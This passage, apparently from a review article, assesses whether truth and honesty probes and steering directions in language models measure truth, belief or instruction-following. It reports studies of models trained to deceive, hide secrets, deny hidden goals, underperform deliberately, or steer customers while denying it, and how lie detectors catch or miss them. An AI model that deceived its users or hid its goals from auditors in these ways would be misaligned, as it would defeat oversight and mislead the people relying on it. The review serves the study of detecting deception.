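| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
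| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss would be the same if the probe swapped its answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method's probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment for bias towards one label, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These substantially misled only UnifiedQA, whose answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy. The probe's accuracy on that model was 82.1% without these examples and 83.8% with them. This is evidence that the probe did more than detect the answer the model was about to give.

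### Why other features fit the same loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

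[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of words, and no probe can have a lower loss. The proof would work for any other property, because it doesn't depend on what the property is.

This shows that such a probe is possible, but not that training on real activations would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested that with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probe was supposed to learn whether a review was positive or negative. They modified the prompts so that Alice, a character introduced as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave a positive or negative opinion at random. Contrast-consistent search then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Two other unsupervised methods did the same.

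All three methods predicted sentiment well when the prompt left out Alice's opinion. Logistic regression with labels worked well with or without her opinion, so the activations still contained the sentiment of the review. The unsupervised methods had picked up a more prominent feature instead. That feature may have been Alice's opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one Alice had used.

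The loss also seems to contribute little to the method's success. Principal component analysis of the differences within each contrast pair ignores the consistency conditions but gave similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have related problems, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and each person's beliefs can be consistent.

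Labels solved the problem here because Alice's opinions were unrelated to the correct labels. In TruthfulQA, negation is correlated with truth, so labels alone can't separate them. Ruling out style requires changing the data as well as supplying labels.

### Plausible falsehoods and model-written answers

Azaria and Mitchell trained their 2023 probe on statements made by filling templates with facts about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Most of the false statements contain a random wrong value, which can produce absurdities such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." A probe could label that sentence false because it is absurd, without tracking truth in general. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, some later honesty probes use only the true scientific facts from this dataset and vary the instructions, so absurd falsehoods can't explain their results.

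In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) replaced the random falsehoods with plausible ones. They measured plausibility by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% of candidate sentences with the lowest perplexity, and allowed only false versions whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true version's.

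Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, was trained on all topics except one and tested on the one left out. Each topic has its own templates, so the probe had to work on sentence patterns it had not seen. The table shows its accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7B.

| Topic | Random falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods, trained on random ones | Plausible falsehoods, trained on plausible ones |
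|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
| Inventions | 88.5% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| Chemical elements | 70.1% | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| Animals | 78.8% | 58.4% | 63.2% |
| Companies | 86.7% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| Average | 83.2% | 74.5% | 76.9% |

The probe kept roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing when plausible falsehoods replaced random ones. The plausible falsehoods often had lower perplexity than the true statements, so a probe that simply labeled likelier text as true would have done badly. The animal statements were much easier to classify with random falsehoods, although the new dataset has only 116 sentences on that topic.

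Servedio and colleagues then trained and tested the probe on the models' own answers. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and had GPT-4o mini label the answers. The true and false answers therefore come from the same model and the same questions, which removes most differences in style and topic. The probe's average accuracy was at most 59% in Llama 2-7B and 58% in OPT-6.7B.

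This control may remove more than style. A model that answers a question correctly only half the time may have no settled belief about it. If so, even a perfect probe for belief could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A fairer test would also include questions that the model can answer reliably but sometimes gets wrong, as in the examples that Simhi and colleagues collected.

### Statements that look less like familiar text

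*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 result by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced ordinary probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. This could mean that the probes learned the wrong direction, or that the model no longer represents truth in a readable way.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by training new probes on each altered version of a dataset. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They tested ten models on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

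Linear and non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order raised the statements' perplexity, even though the probes had been trained on text altered in the same way. Translating the statements lowered the AUROC more, without measurably raising perplexity.

The retrained non-linear probe performed no worse on negated statements, so the model still represents whether they are true, as Bürger and colleagues' account implies.

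Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on a superficial resemblance to their training text. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model can't always recognise the fact in an altered sentence, since enough typos can make a city's name unreadable. P(True), the model's own judgement of the statements, deteriorated faster than the probes did. A direction that tracks belief should weaken when the model can't recognise the fact, so the probes' decline doesn't show that the original direction measured style.

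Haller and colleagues also did not test natural paraphrases, the most useful control, because it is hard to generate many that are unusual but keep the same meaning. A paraphrase such as "Japan is home to Tokyo" would change the wording while leaving the fact easy to recognise. If retrained probes failed on such sentences, the case that the probes rely on superficial resemblance would be much stronger.

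### Being an answer and being the correct answer

The choice of what to compare can introduce a confounder even if the answers are well balanced. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding a direction from 50 questions. The "standard" direction is the average activation with the correct answer minus the average with no answer. The "contrastive" direction subtracts the average with wrong answers instead.

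Suppose that adding any answer to a question moves the activation by about 10 along one axis, and that correct answers also move it by 1 along a second axis and wrong answers by −1. The standard direction is (10, 1) and the contrastive direction is (0, 2). Now suppose that on a new question the correct answer is at (9.5, 1) and a wrong answer is at (10.5, −1). Taking dot products with the standard direction gives scores of 96 for the correct answer and 104 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The contrastive direction gives 2 and −2, which ranks the correct answer higher.

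Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions that Yu and colleagues also used. The table compares both directions with a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Model | Log-probability | Standard direction | Contrastive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
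| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The standard direction's accuracy was close to chance in two of the three models, but it was far more consistent across questions. Its average shift was 27 to 49 times as large as the variation around it, compared with 8 to 10 times for the contrastive direction. Consistency is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents correctness, because the mere presence of an answer produces a very consistent shift. The exception was a later layer of Llama-3.2-1B, where the two directions were almost identical and the standard one was slightly more accurate.

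This criticism applies to any direction found by comparing correct answers with an empty or neutral prompt. Most truth directions, including Marks and Tegmark's, already come from comparing true statements with false ones, so the criticism doesn't apply to them.

Subtracting wrong answers removes what all answers share but keeps any difference in style between correct and wrong ones. Armstrong and colleagues used the contrastive direction from ARC to choose among five answers a model had written to each trivia question. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most likely answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. The researchers attribute the failure to the difference between ARC's short options and the model's longer, more varied replies.

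Armstrong and colleagues found their largest gains on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. A direction trained on 50 TruthfulQA questions chose the correct answer 72 to 81% of the time, compared with 29 to 40% for log-probability. They interpret the gap as knowledge that the models have but don't use when generating text. The direction trained on ARC improved on log-probability by only 5 to 13 points, so most of the gain depended on training with TruthfulQA's own answers, and a direction that picked up the style of those answers would show the same pattern.

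Namjoo and colleagues' six features probably can't explain the whole gain, since they reach only 69% with two options and would do worse with more. But activations also contain many cues to style that are subtler than a count of negations. Testing the TruthfulQA direction on the pairs with reversed style would show how much of its accuracy depends on those cues.

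## Does the direction track truth or what the model has been told to say?

Developers normally want a chat model to answer truthfully, so a true answer is usually also an obedient one. A probe trained on such answers could learn to detect either truth or obedience. The difference matters most when someone instructs a model to say something false or rewards it for doing so, because that is when people would want a lie detector.

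### A game with allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu used a game to separate what is true from what the model has been told to say. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag with the value 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with one of two letters whose meanings change at random on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

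| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the prescribed answer are identical. Training a "truth probe" is then the same calculation as training a "prescribed-answer probe" and gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither training on more conversations with allies nor high accuracy on new ones can show whether the probe tracks truth or the prescribed answer.

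With rivals, the two labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true value is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the true value is 0. The AUROC for truth is

A = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true value is 0, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer swaps the two scores:

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁) = 1 − A

The two AUROCs must therefore add up to 1. If the probe gives scores of 2 and 5 when the true value is 1, and 3 and 7 when it is 0, only one of the four pairs (5 above 3) is in the right order for truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

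In three separate runs, Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. The trained models gave every rival in the evaluation a false answer. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rivals, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true value was therefore still linearly readable, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

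The mixed probe had labelled examples of rivals and about twice as much training data (700 examples instead of 350), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the mixed probe might read a copy of that bit retained from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

To address the second limit, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe was reading a value the model had computed. However, no model learned to deceive rivals reliably in this version, so Jayabahu could not reproduce the near-zero score.

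The game also can't show whether a probe detects the prescribed answer or the answer the model is about to write, because the trained Gemma models always gave rivals the prescribed answer. A probe that detected the upcoming answer would also have scored about 0.006.

Even when two properties coincide perfectly in the training data, a probe doesn't have to learn the wrong one. A Llama and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and probes trained on the ally cases had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969, respectively. Bürger and colleagues' account of negation has the same structure, with affirmative statements corresponding to allies and negated statements to rivals.

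### Two probes that pass the same check

In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 system prompts instructing it to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt and kept it fixed, and trained a new probe on ally trials under each of the other prompts. Under one of these prompts, both the fixed and new probes were perfectly accurate on ally trials, so both would have passed a test on honest conversations. But on the same rival trials, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for truth, while the new one had an AUROC of 0.080.

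Across the 14 prompts, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. A researcher who retrained the probe for each prompt could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in how the model represents truth.

Probes trained with the honesty recipe face a similar ambiguity, because their label is whether the instruction asked for deception. Let d_h be the share of answers that are lies after an honest instruction, and d_d the share after a deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common, the label matches whether the model lied in a proportion

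½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases. For a model that lies 5% of the time after honest instructions and 90% of the time after deceptive ones, this is 0.925. It reaches 1 for a perfectly obedient model, so the better a model follows instructions, the harder it is to tell a lie detector from an instruction detector.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters outside a game. Its detectors separated truthful responses from instructed lies with a paired AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model deceived without being instructed to. This gap would appear if the detectors were picking up the instruction to deceive, although spontaneous falsehoods could also be harder to detect because the model believes some of them.

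### Flat-earthers and medieval physicians

A role-play prompt can call for false answers without telling the model to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave three models short system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The 15 characters also included an astrologer, a medieval physician, a Harry Potter wizard and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models answered yes-or-no questions to which the character would give a false answer, then answered them again in the role of a helpful assistant.

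The researchers kept 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character. Each model gave two answers per question, for a total of 8,916 responses. The default belief determines the labels, so the flat-earther's answer counts as a lie even though a flat-earther would believe it.

In this dataset, every lie follows a character prompt and every honest answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them perfectly just by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the character prompt. A probe for default belief should still score the assistant's answer that the Earth is round above the flat-earther's.

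They also built three tests in which the true answer always conflicts with a rival property:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and most of the recorded answers are wrong. For the next question, the model assigns more probability to the false answer than to the true one in every test case.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether the reply should agree with her, so neither 42 nor 13 disobeys it.
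- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The study covers eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table omits two that were each built from a single question. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) developed the follow-up probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to that question.

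| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, leading axis | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
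| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with an incentive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well when each answer follows its own prompt, but two of them fall below chance when both answers follow the character prompt. A mismatch between answer and prompt is not enough to explain this. When both answers followed the assistant prompt, the follow-up probe scored 0.991, even though the flat-earther's answer was now the one that didn't fit.

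Compliance causes the most extreme failures. All seven earlier probes in the table rank the false answer in the right brackets above the true answer in the wrong ones more often than not. A perfect correlation between truth and compliance in the training data can't fully explain this, because the probe trained on plain statements, which came with no instructions, still scored 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to be honest, which could link dishonesty with rule-breaking in their activations.

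The compliance test also does not predict which probes fail in role-play. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt did worst on compliance, at 0.032, but when both answers followed the character prompt, it did best of the earlier probes, at 0.901. Following a formatting rule and staying in character may be different kinds of obedience. The reversal did not appear on Gemma 3 27B, where the same kind of probe scored 0.989 for compliance.

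### Training on true answers that disobey

The new probe is trained on true and false statements in chat replies, plus questions with a misleading instruction. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction. The model gives "No" over 99% of the probability it assigns to the two answers, so the true answer is also unlikely. Jayabahu's mixed training also adds cases in which the true answer differs from the prescribed one.

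The probe scores perfectly on the confounder tests partly because its training data already separate truth from likelihood and compliance, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. It still had to generalize to some extent, since the training data contained no formatting rules and no characters with private beliefs. The better evidence is its score of 0.976 in role-play, where the answers are full sentences about subjects such as astrology and the Moon landing.

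Much of the improvement in role-play came from reading a different token. The plain-statement probe scored 0.607 when it read the end of the statement and 0.898 when it read the marker that ends the model's turn. Chat formatting made little difference. Adding the disobedient answers, which introduced no new topic, raised the score from 0.885 to 0.975. On the compliance test, almost all of the gain came from the disobedient answers.

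The new probe performed worst on fictional characters in all three models, and on Gemma 3 its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693. The researchers suggest that the training text describes some fictional worlds in such detail that models entangle facts about those worlds with facts about the real one.

A probe can pass all three tests and still fail in role-play. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on each test, but only 0.171 in role-play when both answers followed the character prompt. At least one other confounder must therefore affect its score. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character too, so that after saying the Earth is round while playing a flat-earther, it "confesses" to lying.

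### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

A deception detector should not flag false statements that nobody is meant to believe. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with two Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one trained on honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play scenes with an incentive to lie. Every test response counted as honest, so any flag was a false alarm.

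Both probes flagged 87 to 100% of responses in several harmless settings, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a line. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

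Whether these are errors depends on what the probe should measure. A direction for truth should flag a false answer in a "wrong answers only" game, even though the answer deceives nobody. But when the model recites an actor's line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", the line is neither true nor false for the model, so no direction for truth, belief or deceptive intent should confidently classify it as a lie. Translations contain similar lines but are flagged far less often, which suggests that the probes respond partly to the model speaking in character.

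False-alarm rates also depend on the cut-off. These results show that the probes would be unreliable in such settings with the cut-offs Gupta and colleagues used, but they don't show how well the directions rank real lies above harmless falsehoods.

### Does a model in character believe what it says?

If a model playing a flat-earther came to represent the Earth as flat, its claim that the Earth is flat would match its representation, and even a perfect belief probe would not detect a lie. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such changes in models playing historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves," with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

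They scored the statements with truth probes, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also responded to the model's claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

System prompts and biographical examples made the models adopt the characters but barely changed the truth scores. The table gives the results for three kinds of further training on Llama 3.3 70B. The first fine-tunes the model on 300 answers in character. The second, Open Character Training, also teaches the model the character's values and has it describe itself in character. The third trains the model on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model harmful in many other ways.

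| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained only on answers in character stayed in character in 98% of their answers to questions about their identity, yet they usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged. They did not give in to every challenge, since they defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time. For ordinary role-play, the truth scores and the behaviour both suggest that the default belief persists.

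The last row of the table can't be compared directly with the others because it uses different statements. Its rise in truth score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while its other two figures cover 13 categories of falsehood.

The probes are another reason for caution. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements and acknowledge that the probes may track likelihood or coherence. The probe that did poorly in von Klinski and colleagues' role-play test was also trained on plain statements. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested their probe in a chat format, it still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92. They had placed the statements in the user's message rather than in the model's reply, but scoring them as replies gave similar results. Neither check used falsehoods that the model had produced itself in character.

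### Establishing the belief before the lie

Testing an honesty probe requires evidence of the model's beliefs that is independent of the probe. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to keep secrets and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might have learned the reply as a reflex.

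They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One kind believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. On new, similar tasks, these models acted on the gender they had been trained to assume 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other, so the belief extended beyond the training questions.

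The table compares lies told on instruction with lies told by these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it accepts.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
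| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75, so much of the fall to 0.52 came from a cut-off that no longer suited the scores. When Cooney and colleagues gave the models the gender secret in a prompt instead of through training, the follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the instruction probe stayed near chance. Training the models on the secret therefore seems to have weakened the follow-up probe, whereas the instruction probe did poorly on this kind of lie even without that training.

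Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on many of the same models. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether it contained a statement that contradicted the model's beliefs. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. Although the lie could not be identified from the visible text, a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

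AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight such models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe it has this goal in the context of the question. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but attributing the low score to the model's beliefs rather than to the probe requires independent evidence, as Cronbach and Meehl's account of failed predictions implies.

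In this test, a model's false denials are about the subject it was specially trained on, and its honest denials are about other subjects. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the specially trained subject, without detecting lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also elicited beliefs without any special training. They asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model chose the same answer every time. They then asked again with a hint pointing to another answer, and collected replies in which the model kept its original answer and replies in which it switched. Their most flexible probe separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters when the written reasoning was removed.

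This method establishes what the model believed before the hint, but a hint from an answer key could also change that belief. Replies were labelled deceptive if they followed the hint, so obedience is again hard to separate from dishonesty. In the follow-up question, the model was even asked whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key.

These results also do not show that honesty lies along one direction. The most flexible probe, a small neural network that reads many tokens and several layers, consistently beat an average of linear probes on the hint test. In the larger Qwen models, the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked about its answer worked about as well. These probabilities also matched the probe on the models with hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

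### Whose belief should count?

Von Klinski and colleagues judge whether a statement is a lie by the default assistant's belief, because false medical advice can harm a user whether the model is lying or playing a medieval physician. By this standard, the physician's sincere-sounding advice is a lie. A novelist who asked for such a character would find that label strange, and a detector built to this standard would flag most fiction that contradicts the facts.

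The alternative is to judge deception by the beliefs of whichever character is speaking. This avoids treating fiction as deception, but *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites the worry that a model could then deceive people by switching to an ignorant character, even though "no persona is ever lying".

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave like the original model with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers as dishonest, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the character facing free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly classifies that character's denials as honest, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would miss the hidden goal.

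Cooney and colleagues take a middle position, counting a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. Some earlier studies also count statements that contradict a belief the model holds in any other context. The narrower definition suits a detector that reads activations, because a belief that is inactive in the current conversation may not appear in them. Default belief is a better standard for protecting users from false information, and it can be checked by asking the assistant beforehand.

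A low score on the persona-belief test is a failure if the probe is meant to measure the model's default belief, but a success if it is meant to measure the character's belief. On Gemma 4, von Klinski and colleagues' plain-statement probe scored 0.001, so it almost always ranked Nora's false belief above the truth. A measure of the character's belief should also score near 0 when both answers follow a character prompt, but this probe scored 0.626, so it does not consistently track either belief.

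## Does steering along the direction make a model more truthful?

Researchers can also test a direction by steering a model along it and checking whether its answers become more truthful. Some experiments have measured whether the answers are true and others whether the model is honest, and their results differ.

### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. Probes on its activations distinguished true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions itself. The comparison favours the probes, because guessing would make them right half the time. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had information it wasn't using, and tried to make it do so with a method they called inference-time intervention.

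The method steers individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and each one produces its own short list of numbers before the model adds the results to the running total. The method has four steps:

1. Join each question to each of its listed answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the pairs, and rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on the rest. The best head reached 83.3%, while many were no better than guessing.
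3. Keep the top 48 heads. For each one, compute the difference-of-means direction θ and the standard deviation σ of the head's output along it.
4. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every token.

The strength α is the same for all heads, but each head's output shifts by α times σ, its standard deviation along that head's direction. With an α of 15, a σ of 0.2 gives a shift of 3. The shifts are the same at every token, so together they amount to adding one constant vector at each steered layer.

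Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by giving that answer every time. The main score therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Alpaca and Vicuna in the table are versions of LLaMA-7B that other researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

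| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Vicuna's truthfulness rose by 33 points, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84% (the second column divided by the first). As steering strength (α) increased in LLaMA-7B, the combined score rose at first, then fell because the model replied "I have no comment" more and more often.

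The gains in multiple choice, which measures only whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the listed false ones, were much smaller. In a version of the experiment that used 5% of the questions to find the directions, the share of truthful answers LLaMA-7B wrote rose from 31.6% to 49.1%, but its multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Steering could produce this pattern by making the model more cautious or more ready to deny a question's premise, especially on a test whose true answers so often open with a negation. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead of steering worked about as well, with 49.5% of answers truthful and almost all of them informative.

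Two other results favour a broader effect. Without any adjustment, the TruthfulQA vectors raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Li and colleagues also tried a random direction, which left truthfulness almost unchanged at 32.3%. But the random direction changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text much less, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means no change) of 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the truthful direction. A fairer control would have changed those predictions as much as the truthful direction did.

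### Narrow directions help a little and a general one hurts

Ying and colleagues compared the effects of general and narrow directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They extracted both kinds with their two-stage nullspace method.

They tested the directions on 1,024 short factual questions from SimpleQA. For each question, they took the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type from another question, such as one person's name and another's. They then measured how steering at layer 15 changed the gap

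log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering had small effects. The narrow directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, which makes the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one.

The size of the effect depended on how strongly the model already preferred the correct answer. Steering did almost nothing in the 10% of questions where that preference was weakest, and where the model usually preferred the wrong answer. In the 10% where it was strongest, the narrow directions widened the gap by about 0.10 and the general direction narrowed it by about 0.11.

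This looks more like a change in confidence than a push towards truth. A push towards truth could add a constant c to every gap, whatever the model had preferred before. A vector that made the model more confident in everything would instead multiply each gap by 1 + ε, so the change would be proportional to the gap. Here are both with invented numbers:

| Gap before steering | Change from a push towards truth (c = 0.05) | Change from added confidence (ε = 0.01) |
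|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 5 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| −2 | +0.05 | −0.02 |

The narrow directions gave results like those in the last column. The general direction gave the same pattern with the signs reversed, as if it made the model less confident. The changes in the two answers' probabilities also fit this explanation. The effective narrow directions mostly lowered the probability of the wrong answer without changing that of the correct one, while the general direction raised both, and the wrong one more. Spreading probability more evenly helps unlikely answers most, and the wrong answer, a name borrowed from another question, is usually unlikely.

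Yu and colleagues' vector, which favoured whichever answer already had more probability, behaved similarly. But their data included many questions on which the model preferred the wrong answer. The SimpleQA test has few of these, so it can't distinguish added confidence from a truth signal that works only when the model knows the answer. It can't rule out a relevance signal either, because a vector that only kept the model on the subject of the question would also make an unrelated name less likely.

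Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the general direction's failure. One is that the direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. In support of this, the narrow direction for sycophancy lowered the gap more than the general direction. The other is that the general direction is only a sum of narrower ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use as a unit.

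The second explanation doesn't easily explain the sign of the effect. Adding a sum of vectors adds all of its parts, so if the narrow directions help, their sum should help too, unless it also contains something harmful. Sycophancy is a plausible candidate, but then the second explanation reduces to the first. The narrow directions are also perpendicular to the general one by construction, so they can't be its parts. Ying and colleagues don't report the effect of random directions, so it's unclear how unusual a change of 0.05 or −0.07 is.

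### Steering towards honesty

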